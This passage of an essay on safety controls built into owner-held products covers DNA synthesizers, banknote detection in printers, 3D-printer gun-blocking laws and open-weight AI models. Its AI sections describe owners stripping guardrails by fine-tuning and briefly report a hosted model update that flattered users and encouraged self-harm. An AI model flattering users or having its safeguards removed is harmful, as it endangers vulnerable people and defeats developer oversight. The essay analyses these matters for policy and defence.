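# Safety controls on hardware and AI models that the user owns

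## What it means to put a safety control in something the user owns

An embedded control is a check or limit that a maker builds into a product and expects to keep working after the product is sold. Some printers will not reproduce banknotes, games consoles run only discs their makers have licensed, some laboratory machines check DNA sequences before making them, and AI developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. In each case, the person the control restrains also holds the product that contains it. Such a product is owner-controlled, meaning that its holder can open, modify, copy or disconnect it without the maker's consent. A bypass is any change or workaround that lets the owner do what the maker meant to prevent. Engineers have worked on preventing bypasses for decades, mostly to protect money and copyright. This work now also matters in biosecurity and AI safety, where a failure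 could do much more harm than letting someone copy a film.

DNA synthesis illustrates the difficulty. A laboratory that wants a particular stretch of DNA usually enters the sequence on a company's website, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Most such companies first compare the order with the DNA of known pathogens and toxins. They do this on their own premises, so a customer who wants to evade the check has to deceive the company or find a less strict one. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA to order in the user's own laboratory, so no company is involved in making it. The machine is about the size of a minifridge, according to *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (Carter, Yassif and Isaac 2023), a study for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, warned that the added privacy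 could let a user make pathogen DNA without detection. Any check on the sequence now has to run on, or through, a machine that belongs to the person being checked.

US officials faced this problem when they tried to write guidance for these machines. In a 2022 public comment to ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, a federal commenter asked whether the manufacturer or the owner was responsible for continuing to screen, and who would receive the report if the machine flagged something. The commenter thought that at least data logging and user log-ins should be mandatory.

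### What an owner can do that a customer cannot

Anderson and Kuhn (1996) wrote in *Tamper Resistance*, a paper on the weaknesses of supposedly secure chips, that the critical question for any protected device is "whether an opponent can obtain unsupervised access". Their example of a device that opponents could not access unsupervised is the security module that banks use to generate and check customers' PINs. A service engineer who visited more than once could defeat the module's protection. This did not much worry banks, because much of the protection came from keeping the modules under observation in a computer room and closely controlling service visits. Pay-TV cards, SIM cards and the tokens for prepaid electricity meters are not supervised in this way, so an opponent can work on them alone and can usually get several.

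Owners have physical access to a device and can spend as much time on it as they like, whereas a company that receives a suspicious order can slow the customer down or close the account. Owners can also experiment in private. IFP calls a fully offline synthesizer an adversary's ideal scenario because the most the machine can do is refuse to make a sequence. Nobody learns of the attempt, so nobody becomes more suspicious after repeated attempts. The cost of experimenting varies enormously between products. IFP lists one current synthesizer at $292,000, so ruining a few to learn how they work would be expensive, while a smartcard costs very little.

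The owner can also disconnect the product, which prevents the maker from doing anything it had planned to do later, such as updating a list of forbidden items, reading the logs or withdrawing permission. The owner can pass the product on to someone the maker has never heard of. Many of the experts whom Carter and colleagues interviewed worried about a secondhand market, in which the manufacturer has vetted only the first buyer. If the product consists of information, the owner can copy it, and the maker then no longer knows how many copies exist.

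AI models involve all of these powers, and they allow an unusually direct comparison because a developer can offer much the same model as a hosted service or with open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training sets and that determine what the model produces. In a hosted service, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a business partner, and users send in text and get text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware. A guardrail is trained behaviour that makes a model refuse harmful requests, or an added filter that blocks them.

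A developer that hosts its model can update the filters, revoke a user's access, watch for patterns of misuse or shut the system down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that none of these interventions works once the weights are published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but existing copies would have kept working.

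The owner of a downloaded model can weaken or remove both kinds of guardrail. A filter is a separate program that runs beside the model, and the owner can choose not to run it. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, but the owner can change those by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Fine-tuning is common and mostly benign; businesses use it to adapt a general model to their own documents or tone. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. Changing a model's weights or internal workings in a way that weakens or removes its guardrails is called model tampering.

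Hosted services are not safe either, since people can get harmful answers out of hosted models with cleverly worded prompts. But the host may notice, and can change something for every user at once. Hosted and user-owned models lie on a spectrum, which Zhang describes as running from purely internal use through gated access to unrestricted download. Zhang puts the important boundary at public weights, because that step is irreversible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts, also states that nobody can recall weights after release.

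### The vocabulary of tampering

Sellers like to call devices "tamper-proof". According to the encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* (Smith, 2011), the engineers who build these devices regard that as only an aspiration and prefer to discuss more modest properties.

Tamper-resistance is how much skill, time and money it takes to defeat a control. A good bicycle lock can be cut, but cutting it takes longer than a thief wants to spend in a busy street. Someone who owns a product can work on its safety controls at home, in private and without the thief's time pressure.

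A product is tamper-evident if interfering with it leaves traces that someone can later detect. For example, a shopper can see from the raised button on a jam jar's lid that somebody has already opened it. Smith gives the security seal as the basic case and notes that seals are often easy to defeat. Even a perfect seal needs an inspector, so tamper-evidence is most useful where a product comes back for servicing or where someone has the right to visit, and is of very little use in a private house.

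A tamper response is a device's reaction to interference that it has detected. Some cash boxes stain the notes with ink when a robber forces the box open. The bank security module works similarly. Anderson and Kuhn describe it as basically a safe with a microcomputer inside. Opening the lid cuts the power to the memory, which erases the cryptographic keys. This guards against the bank's own programmers, who could otherwise read customers' PINs. Erasing the keys protects a secret only while it is still inside the box, so this kind of response can't protect an AI model whose weights are already public.

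A root of trust is a component, usually in a chip, that other checks depend on and whose code or keys the owner is not supposed to be able to change. When someone switches on a modern phone, a small fixed program in the chip confirms that the next program carries the maker's digital signature. That program then confirms the one after it, and so on until the phone is running. If the fixed program is unsound, the later checks can't be relied on.

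With remote authorisation, a device acts only after a server outside the owner's control approves the job. A shop's card terminal works this way when it waits for the bank before accepting a payment. Benchtop synthesizers in the United States are now moving towards this design. The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. It applies only to those who take federal research money. Remote authorisation can also work without a live connection. For laboratories that keep their machines off the internet, IFP describes a system where a central server screens the order and issues a digital certificate for that one sequence, and someone then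 carries the permission into the building on a hardware token.

In remote attestation, a device produces a cryptographic statement of which software it is running, and a distant party can check that statement. Some banking apps rely on something similar to block use on phones whose owners have altered the operating system. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the attester. In one of the document's examples, a bank's system declines to transact with any machine not known to be in a good state. Attestation restrains owners only when they want something that the relying party can withhold. It also complements remote authorisation, because it can give a server that approves jobs evidence that the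 machine requesting approval will obey the answer. Both depend in practice on a root of trust, a component located in the owner's building.

### Three kinds of misuser

Whether a control works depends on who is trying to defeat it. Anderson and Kuhn borrowed a classification of attackers from an article on IBM's security products. It has three classes: clever outsiders, who are intelligent but have limited knowledge and equipment; knowledgeable insiders, who have specialist training and good tools; and funded organisations, which can assemble whole teams. All three are trying hard to defeat the control. Most people who might misuse a mass-market product are not, so a slightly different division is more useful here.

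A casual misuser has no special knowledge of the control, makes little effort, and usually gives up when refused, unless someone else has supplied an easy workaround. This person need not be malicious. Interviewees told Carter and colleagues that a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher annoyed by small delays or a follow-up question from the manufacturer might feel justified in circumventing the screening. A skilled misuser is an individual or small group with technical ability, some equipment and patience. This category covers both the outsiders and the insiders in IBM's classification. A well-funded organisation, such as a large criminal enterprise or a state, can hire specialists, buy many units to experiment on and use the best analytical tools.

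A control can stop casual misusers but fail completely against an organisation, and stopping casual misusers may be all its maker wanted. A colour copier that will not copy banknotes is useful if it stops an office worker, even though it has no effect on a counterfeiting gang with its own press. The experts in the benchtop study similarly held that no feasible mechanism in their field would eliminate all risk, and that the available ones were better thought of as "speed bumps".

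Zhang finds that AI developers' risk assessments routinely leave their assumptions about the misuser implicit or inconsistent, and proposes stating six attributes in advance: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Separating the first two is especially helpful because the ability to defeat a lock on a machine and expertise in virology don't necessarily go together. Carter and colleagues argue similarly that screening on synthesizers adds hacking to the skills a small group would need. However, a person with enough training to misuse dangerous DNA may look exactly like a legitimate researcher and may work at a legitimate institution, so checks on buyers could be weakest against those they most need to stop.

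The three categories overlap. In 1996 amateur pay-TV hackers and students were already breaking smartcards, and people with small budgets could rent time on laboratory equipment worth millions of dollars. Anderson and Kuhn also reported a weakness in a device that a government signals agency had described as "the most secure processor generally available". Chips have changed a great deal since then, but people with small budgets can probably still rent expensive tools. More important, a skilled person who finds a bypass can share it with casual misusers who lack the skill to find it themselves.

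### Five questions about any such control

Much of the difference between a control that lasts and one that collapses comes down to the answers to five questions.

1. What does the control have to recognise? A banknote is a comparatively easy target, because its issuer can print a mark on it for machines to find. Dangerous DNA is harder. Somebody has to maintain a list of sequences, the list changes, and vaccine researchers have good reasons to make some of what is on it. With an AI model, the harmfulness of a request may depend on who is asking and why, which the words need not reveal. Errors hurt in both directions, since a missed case lets harm through and a false alarm gives an honest owner a motive to look for a bypass.

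2. Who makes the decision, and where? Carter and colleagues contrast a "phone home" synthesizer, which sends each sequence to the manufacturer or a secure server, with one that screens on the device or a local server. Local screening keeps the customer's work confidential and can run offline, but it puts the check within the owner's reach, and IFP doubts that a list held entirely on the device could stay up to date. Sending the decision elsewhere protects the list and the judgement. A machine in the owner's laboratory still has to carry out the verdict.

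3. What does the owner still need from outside? Some newer synthesizers may require patented cartridges that only the manufacturer sells, which would give the manufacturer a hold over the machine long after the sale. Someone with an open-weight model needs a suitable computer and electricity. For such models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies the platforms that distribute them and the businesses that deploy them as the main remaining places to check customers and monitor use. Neither can see a person who has already downloaded the file and runs it at home.

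4. Can others copy a bypass? If defeating the control takes hours of delicate work on one chip, the next chip takes hours as well, and the number of altered units stays small. If the bypass is a file, one person's effort can serve everybody who downloads it. A tampered AI model is an extreme case, because the altered product is itself the file, and those who receive it need not perform the alteration at all.

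5. How much harm does one failure do? A forged banknote costs somebody its face value, so a control that stops most attempts has done most of its job. The same success rate could be wholly inadequate against an engineered pathogen, where a single success might be a catastrophe. A failed control is still not the same event as the harm. Whoever obtains the DNA of a virus faces further technical hurdles before having a working virus. For AI the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one way to make the comparison, called marginal risk: the amount by which releasing a model raises the danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. On that measure a single release can look harmless while a long series of them, each adding a little, raises the total risk substantially.

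## Banknote detection in printers, copiers and image software

For centuries, forging a banknote took artistic skill, a press and a lot of money. Most counterfeiters were organised criminals, though some were hostile states, and the size of their operations gave the police several chances to find them. Colour copiers changed this in the 1980s, as did home computers with scanners and inkjet printers later. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, described a new class of "casual counterfeiters", who worked alone and had few or none of the traditional skills.

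The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) warned that a technically minded amateur could now experiment with counterfeiting "in relative privacy" and share the results over computer networks. According to the council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), digital equipment produced less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States in 1995 and 54% in 2005. Police also find it very hard to track someone who occasionally prints a few notes at home.

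The 2006 committee sorted counterfeiters into five classes: primitive ones who alter notes by hand, hobbyists with a desktop computer, petty criminals who invest in equipment, professional groups, and states. Banknote detection mainly defends against the hobbyists, who roughly correspond to the casual misusers described earlier.

Central banks had started work on the problem in the early 1990s. The central banks of the G10, a group of large economies, set up a study group on colour copiers and scanners, according to the trade publication Currency News. That group grew into the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which now has 36 central banks and note-printing authorities as members. Its main idea was to make copying equipment refuse to copy banknotes.

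### Marks on the note and detectors in the machine

Banknotes already had some protection against copiers, because their fine line patterns produce visible interference when copied at low resolution. But *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) explains that modern high-resolution equipment made this protection ineffective. The next step was to print something on the note that a machine could detect.

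The first such mark to become public was the EURion constellation. Kuhn (2002) reported in *The EURion Constellation* that colour copiers which refuse to copy banknotes search for a simple pattern of five small circles. The name combines the constellation Orion with EUR, the currency code for the euro. Banknotes have carried the pattern since about 1996, and designers often work it into the picture. On a former £20 note showing the composer Edward Elgar, the circles were the heads of musical notes. A 1994 patent application suggests that the Japanese electronics company Omron designed the system, but its inventors and users have kept the technical details secret.

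The second mark belongs to the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), which the central banks introduced in 2004 to cover personal computers, scanners and home printers. According to Currency News, the system is based on a digital watermark made by the US company Digimarc. A digital watermark is a pattern of slight variations spread through an image, which people do not notice but suitable software can detect. When a user tries to reproduce a protected note, the process stops and the user gets a message, typically with a link to a website about the rules for reproducing currency.

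The two marks are distinct, though people often treat them as one. Murdoch, a security researcher then at Cambridge, examined the software detector when it was new. *Software Detection of Currency* reports that the detector differed from the system in colour copiers, and that the EURion pattern was neither necessary nor sufficient to trigger it. A note can carry both marks, so that a copier recognises one and an image editor the other.

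The central banks supply the CDS detector to manufacturers as a finished module. Murdoch found it in Adobe Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard printer drivers and Canon scanner software, and noted that even the software's developers did not know how the detection worked. All the major inkjet manufacturers were cooperating with the central banks around the time of the launch. CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes adoption as voluntary and credits the companies with recognising the harm that counterfeits do to their customers. It also says that a number of countries are considering legislation, procurement preferences and import restrictions, so some manufacturers may also have wanted to avoid a legal requirement.

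The check runs entirely on equipment that the user owns, without a server or anyone's approval. A local check's list of forbidden items usually goes out of date, but here the central banks put the identifying information on the banknote. An old printer should therefore recognise a note introduced after the printer was made, provided the note carries the same mark.

Detection needs both a detector in the printer and marks on the note, so old printers without detectors will copy marked notes, and new printers cannot recognise old notes that lack the marks. The United States has never recalled or demonetised its currency, so its unmarked notes remain valid while old machines remain in use. Countries that withdraw earlier designs can remove the unmarked notes, though not the old machines.

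### Tracking dots

Many colour laser printers and copiers also print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on every page that identifies the machine and records the date and time. This control is easy to confuse with banknote detection but has a different purpose. Xerox and Canon developed it in the mid-1980s, and Xerox wanted to calm fears that people would use its colour copiers to counterfeit money.

The dots don't stop a counterfeiter from printing notes. They help only if an investigator later obtains one of the notes and can connect the machine to a person through sales or service records, or by finding the printer. The public didn't learn of the dots until 2004, so for most of their first two decades they could have helped investigators but can't have deterred many people.

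The dots also affect far more people than the banknote detector does, because they appear on letters, leaflets and leaked documents too. The detector interferes only with people trying to reproduce currency.

### What happened to counterfeiting

The share of counterfeits made on printers doesn't seem to have fallen after 2004, as one might expect if the CDS had been very effective. According to Secret Service figures in Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014), inkjet and laser printers produced nearly 60% of the $88.7 million in counterfeits recovered in the United States in the previous fiscal year. This is not quite comparable with the 54% for 2005, since one figure appears to be a share of value and the other a share of notes. The share could also have risen because printers kept getting better and cheaper. But printer counterfeiting clearly continued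 through the first decade of the CDS.

In *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, Federal Reserve economist Judson (2025) estimates that at most about one in 40,000 U.S. notes in circulation is counterfeit, and probably closer to one in 80,000. The corresponding estimate from 2005 data was one in 10,000. The value of counterfeits passed in the United States rose from $39.7 million in fiscal 2000 to $102 million in fiscal 2023, but the value of genuine currency in circulation more than quadrupled over roughly the same period.

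Judson thinks that more secure banknotes and better public education explain at least part of the fall in the rate, and that it is impossible to know for certain how much each contributed. The paper does not mention the CDS.

The fall in suspected counterfeit $100 notes is weak evidence that the detector works. Federal Reserve processing found 41.3 suspected counterfeits per million $100 notes in fiscal 2000 and 12.3 in 2012, and the CDS was introduced midway through that period. However, the first $100 note with the EURion pattern did not enter circulation until October 2013, so the copier mark can't have caused the decline. Earlier $100 notes may have carried the digital watermark, which can't be ruled out because US authorities do not comment on confidential features. Even so, Judson offers a simpler explanation, which is that redesigned notes with better visible security were replacing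 older ones in those years.

Currency News' *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting* points out that the usual measure, counterfeits per million genuine notes in circulation, includes many genuine notes that nobody is using for payments. If people hoard more cash, the rate falls even when shops receive as many fakes as before.

British figures are useful because the mark that detectors look for stayed the same while the number of counterfeits varied widely. The £20 note has carried the EURion pattern since 1999. The Bank of England's *Banknote statistics* show 286,000 counterfeit £20 notes in 2010, 564,000 in 2012, 174,000 in 2015 and 434,000 in 2018. The total for all denominations fell from 747,000 in 2012 to 99,000 in 2024. Retra (2026), a British retail trade body, reports that this was the lowest in more than 30 years. The total then doubled to 200,000 in 2025.

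The Bank attributes the reduction since 2019 to polymer notes, the withdrawal of paper notes, police action and the move to electronic payments. Police action alone could have a very large effect. In 2019, bulk seizures removed 536,000 counterfeits before they reached circulation, more than the 455,000 found in circulation that year. The effect of a printer control would be very hard to detect among changes of this size.

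Euro counterfeiting has also declined. All euro notes have carried the EURion pattern since their introduction in 2002. The National Research Council's 2007 study estimated that there were 65 counterfeits per million euro notes. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports 14 per million, with 444,000 counterfeits withdrawn during the year, 20% fewer than in 2024. Because the pattern was there from the start, it can't by itself explain the decline, although its effect may have grown as people replaced old equipment.

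There is more direct evidence that the control does not stop all counterfeiting. Judson describes lower-quality counterfeits as typically made with inkjet printers or copiers, and nearly 90% of counterfeit US notes of $20 or less are lower-quality. So two decades after the CDS appeared, ordinary equipment still seems to produce most of the fakes that American shoppers are likely to encounter. The statistics do not show whether the counterfeiters used old machines, products without a detector, or a bypass.

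This evidence doesn't show that the detector is useless, because the counterfeits it prevents never appear in the statistics and there is no public count of refused jobs. The 2006 committee's judgement still seems about right. It thought that simple copy protection might deter an opportunist but would not stop "a criminal with intent", because "hacks" were increasingly available online. The detector has probably discouraged a fair number of people who tried copying a note out of curiosity or on impulse, but the available data don't show whether that number is large enough to matter.

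### Secrecy, privacy and lawful copying

Companies that install the CDS do not know how its code works, and their customers can't examine it either. The argument for secrecy is that a counterfeiter who knew what triggers the detector could avoid it more easily. Security engineers tend to distrust protection that depends on secrecy, and the mark that copiers detect did become public when Kuhn published the EURion pattern, about six years after it first appeared on notes. Copiers went on detecting it and central banks went on printing it, so secrecy about the mark may matter less than its users assumed. CBCDG describes the CDS as one layer of protection among several, alongside the security features that the public can see.

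CBCDG says that the CDS does not track the use of computers or imaging tools, and that independent third-party testing has confirmed that it does not affect privacy. The group does not name the testers, but its claim is fairly believable because a local detector does not need to send data anywhere. The claim covers only the CDS, so it does not answer complaints about tracking dots.

Banknote detection can also interfere with lawful copying. When the detector appeared in Photoshop, some artists and graphic designers complained that it would obstruct legitimate work with images of money. The law in many places allows such images under certain conditions. For example, the Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes* explains that reproductions must not be double-sided and must be at least 25% larger or smaller than the real note. A detector can't tell whether the user intends to meet those conditions.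 The central banks have responded by publishing each country's rules, and US authorities offer approved images for download. This is a reasonable solution for someone illustrating a news article, but less so for an artist who wants to work from a scan.

The mark can also appear on documents unrelated to central banks. In December 2025, settlement cheques sent to victims of a data breach at a US health insurer carried several EURion constellations. Preventing people from copying cheques is sensible, but any issuer who prints the pattern on a document can make some copiers refuse to copy it without the owner's consent.

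### Why the arrangement has lasted

Central banks and manufacturers have kept cooperating on banknote detection even though the detector can be bypassed. By January 2004, the technology press was already reporting that the version in image software was easy to defeat. Manufacturers kept installing it, and the central banks renewed their agreement with Digimarc two years early, for a term running from January 2023 to the end of 2029.

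One explanation is that few companies make printers and copiers, so the central banks could reach most of the market without a law. This explanation is much weaker for software, because there are many image editors, some of them free, and a program's author can leave the detector out. The system did not need complete coverage, or it would have failed early on.

A better explanation is that a bypass is worth very little. Someone who gets past the detector has only a picture of a banknote, without the right paper, watermark, security thread or colour-shifting ink. Spending it is a serious crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison in Britain, and the usual gain is the value of a small note. Honest owners have almost no reason to want a bypass, so there is little demand for easy ones. Professional gangs may want better quality than a home printer offers. People still found and shared workarounds,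 but the low value of a bypass probably limited how many others used them.

The other strong explanation is that somebody checks the note again when the counterfeiter tries to spend it. The 2006 committee described counterfeiting as a sequence of production, stockpiling, passing and circulation, and a detector in a printer acts only on the first stage. The later checks are largely independent of that detector. In its 2007 study, the National Research Council listed the digital deterrence system among the features that commercial banknote-authentication machines did not use, so getting past the detector in a printer does not help a counterfeit note get past a bank's machine.

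This second check often fails at first. The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeit banknotes in circulation* reports that some fakes withdrawn in Germany had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them and imitated no security features. Judson notes that some retailers prefer to accept a suspicious note rather than risk a confrontation. But a fake has to pass repeatedly to stay in circulation, and Secret Service investigators find that counterfeits rarely survive more than a couple of transactions. The counterfeiter also has to keep finding new people to cheat, because those who have lost money become wary. Total losses therefore stay small. The $102 million passed in fiscal 2023 came to about 30 cents per US resident, and credit card fraud cost more than a hundred times as much in 2021.

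The low value of a bypass and the second check seem to matter most, since they make it tolerable for the detector to fail. The short list of targets keeps the detector from annoying people. The number of banknote designs is limited, and ordinary photographs and documents are unlikely to contain the mark by accident, so most owners never learn that their printer has a detector. Few other controls have targets whose makers want machines to recognise them. People who design guns for 3D printing, for instance, have no reason to add a mark that would make a printer refuse their designs.

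## Laws requiring 3D printers to refuse gun parts

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design. Hobbyists and businesses use them to make toys, prosthetic limbs and aircraft parts, and some models cost a few hundred dollars. They can also make guns or gun parts from designs that people share online. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that aim to make printers block those jobs. Neither requirement has taken effect, so there are no results to examine yet, unlike with the banknote controls. The main dispute is over whether a printer can detect gun parts well enough for such a law to work.

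The laws respond to the spread of "ghost guns", which have no serial number and are often homemade. People who make one avoid the background check that a licensed dealer would run, and police who recover one have little to trace. According to US Justice Department figures cited in an Associated Press report on New York's law (Lieb, 2026), the number of privately made guns that police recovered in crimes and submitted for tracing rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. However, many ghost guns come from kits, and the department did not specify how many came from printers, so we can't tell from these figures how much even a perfect printer control could achieve.

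### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's measure on 27 May 2026, according to the trade site 3DPrint.com in *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. The measure is in Part C of the state budget (S. 9005-C / A. 10005-C). The New York State Senate publishes the main section as *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026).

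That section defines "blocking technology" as hardware, software or firmware that can stop a printer from starting any job until a detection algorithm has evaluated and cleared the file. The algorithm must detect complete firearms, major components, unfinished frames and receivers (the parts that house a gun's firing mechanism), and parts that convert a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The definition of a printer also covers digitally controlled machines that cut material away, such as the CNC mills found in many workshops.

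The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services will write the detailed rules. Within 90 days of the law's effective date, the division, the Department of State and the State University of New York must convene a working group of experts in fields such as 3D printing, digital security and firearms regulation. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards for detection and safeguards against circumvention. The division then has nine months to issue rules, and the sales requirement takes effect a year after that. The whole process takes about three years, consistent with the Associated Press's estimate of 2029 at the earliest.

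The requirement may never take effect. If the working group decides that blocking technology is not technologically feasible, the division does not have to issue rules until the group decides that it is. Without rules, the one-year countdown to the sales requirement does not begin.

The law also authorises the division to build a library of gun blueprints, including scans of guns that police have seized. Printer manufacturers, software vendors and other experts could use the library to develop detectors, but the division must forbid them to publish its contents. Many gun designs are already public, so a leak would probably matter most for designs scanned from seized guns. A leak would also reveal which designs the detectors were built to recognise.

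The sales ban is in a second section, which the state senate publishes as *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). The attorney general and anyone who suffers damage from a violation can sue the seller. A penalty of $5,000 per product applies to a "gun industry member", a term defined in another part of state law, so it is unclear whether an ordinary electronics shop would have to pay it. Someone with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence can ask the attorney general for permission to buy a printer without the technology.

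Neither section penalises an owner who disables the check. But the budget law separately makes it a felony to manufacture a ghost gun, or to distribute gun-printing code without the proper licences, as Barros Farrar explains in the Syracuse Law Review article *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*.

### California and Washington

California's bill, AB 2047, was originally much stricter. *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a June analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes that version. From December 2029, it would have banned the sale of any printer that lacked blocking technology or was missing from a state list of models whose makers had vouched for them. It would also have made it a crime to disable the technology with intent to make guns.

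Legislators removed the fixed date, the list and the new crime over the summer. The Assembly approved the amended bill 60 to 18 on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September.

The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), makes the sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards. From July 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for firearm-blocking technology in 3D printers. If a published standard demonstrates that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own requirements. The ban starts a year later. Even if a standard were ready for a first check in July 2027, the ban might not start until mid-2030.

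That standard did not exist when the bill became law, as Morales (2026) noted in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, and the law does not require ASTM to write one. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking, so California's requirement could lapse without ever having restricted a printer.

Owners in California can keep their current printers. But the sales ban as written has no exception for second-hand printers, so selling an old one could become illegal unless the department adds an exception.

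Washington considered two bills and passed only the one that does not require printers to detect anything. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2320* (2026), which the governor signed on 24 March, forbids people to make untraceable guns with a 3D printer or CNC mill. It also forbids them to distribute gun-making code to anyone outside a narrow group of federal licence holders, and forbids anyone outside that group to possess such code with intent to make a gun. A first violation of these provisions usually brings a $500 penalty.

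The other bill, the legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026), would have banned sales after 1 July 2027 of printers without blocking features. It stalled in committee, as the trade publication Fabbaloo reported in *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*. Its text is still useful because it describes how such a control might work in more detail than the laws that passed do.

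To print something, a user normally opens a design in a program called a slicer, which converts the shape into a long list of movements. The printer's firmware, its built-in software, then carries these out. The bill listed three places for the check:

- in the firmware, which would examine every set of instructions it received
- in a single slicer, with the printer refusing instructions from any other program
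- in several approved slicers, each of which would have to prove its identity to the printer.

The first option leaves users free to choose their slicer, but the firmware has to work out the shape of the object from a list of movements. The other two let the detector examine the original design, but they require the printer to reject software that its owner may prefer.

The bill allowed for imperfect detection but set a much more ambitious standard for resisting bypasses, requiring the check to withstand "a user with significant technical skill". Few of the products in the earlier sections could meet that standard, and a printer that costs a few hundred dollars seems unlikely to.

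### Why a gun part is harder to recognise than a banknote

Gun parts carry no mark like the one on banknotes, so the detector has to identify them by shape. The method Lieb describes would check each design against a library of gun parts and reject those that are too similar. Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, compared it to a phone app that identifies a tree or flower from a photograph. But mistakes in detecting gun parts can do more harm than mistakes in identifying plants, and people may alter their designs to avoid detection.

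A part's shape is also a poor indicator of its purpose. In *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), Fabbaloo asks how software could tell a gun barrel from a tube, or a working weapon from a replica. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble a part that converts a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. A detector strict enough to catch every such part will also refuse some hangers, and loosening it will let some gun parts through.

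Even a low error rate could annoy a lot of people. The Association of 3D Printing, an industry group, estimates that there are more than three million printers worldwide. If each ran 50 jobs a year and a detector wrongly refused one harmless job in a thousand (both rates are invented for illustration), there would be about 150,000 wrongful refusals a year, probably far more than the number of people trying to print guns. When almost all jobs are harmless, most refusals can be mistakes even if the detector is fairly accurate. Those mistakes would give honest owners a reason to want a bypass, which banknote detection rarely does.

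People also keep publishing new gun designs, and a 3D printer would need updates to recognise those published after it was made. House Bill 2321 therefore called for a database that makers could update regularly. A printer kept offline would not receive the updates.

Many printers run open-source software, which anyone can change and share. Owners replace printer software for ordinary reasons, such as getting a new feature or keeping an old machine working, so a version without the detector might spread among people with no interest in guns. Fabbaloo's *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing* argues that anyone who operates a 3D printer would see at once that blocking software is nearly unworkable and would achieve little. EFF, Mir's organisation, adds that someone who wants to print guns could build a printer from widely available equipment. A rule on sales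 also wouldn't cover the printers people already own.

Failing to block a gun part is also more serious than failing to block a forged banknote, because a shopkeeper can still reject the note. A printed gun part has to work, but nobody has to accept it as genuine.

### What supporters expect

Barros Farrar summarises supporters' case as a bet that most would-be makers will give up if the printer refuses. Supporters mostly don't argue that blocking will stop everyone. Their case seems to me the most persuasive argument for the laws, because it requires the control to work only against casual misusers. Some of the people involved may well be casual. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* describes a Maryland case in which two high school students brought guns to school and police found a 3D printer, firearms and ammunition at their homes.

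How much the added difficulty would deter people from printing guns depends on how determined they are. Making a gun takes hours of printing and some assembly, so people who attempt it may be more willing to look for a workaround than someone who photocopies a banknote on a whim. There doesn't seem to be good evidence either way.

Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, has said that the New York law could be "a complete game changer", according to ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026). Prosecutors care particularly about tracing guns, which blocking would make easier if it pushed buyers back towards guns with serial numbers. States Newsroom describes an Australian-led study which found that some printing materials have distinct chemical signatures, which might link a seized printed gun to its source material. Like the yellow dots on paper printouts,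 these signatures would help only after somebody had made the gun, but they would not require the printer to add a mark.

The laws may also influence manufacturers before taking effect. Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026) reports that Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to those three large printer makers, urging them to adopt blocking technology. Barros Farrar expects the combined New York and California market to be big enough that manufacturers will include the technology everywhere. That would help with mainstream printers, but volunteers who write open-source software would have no commercial reason to include it.

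### What critics fear

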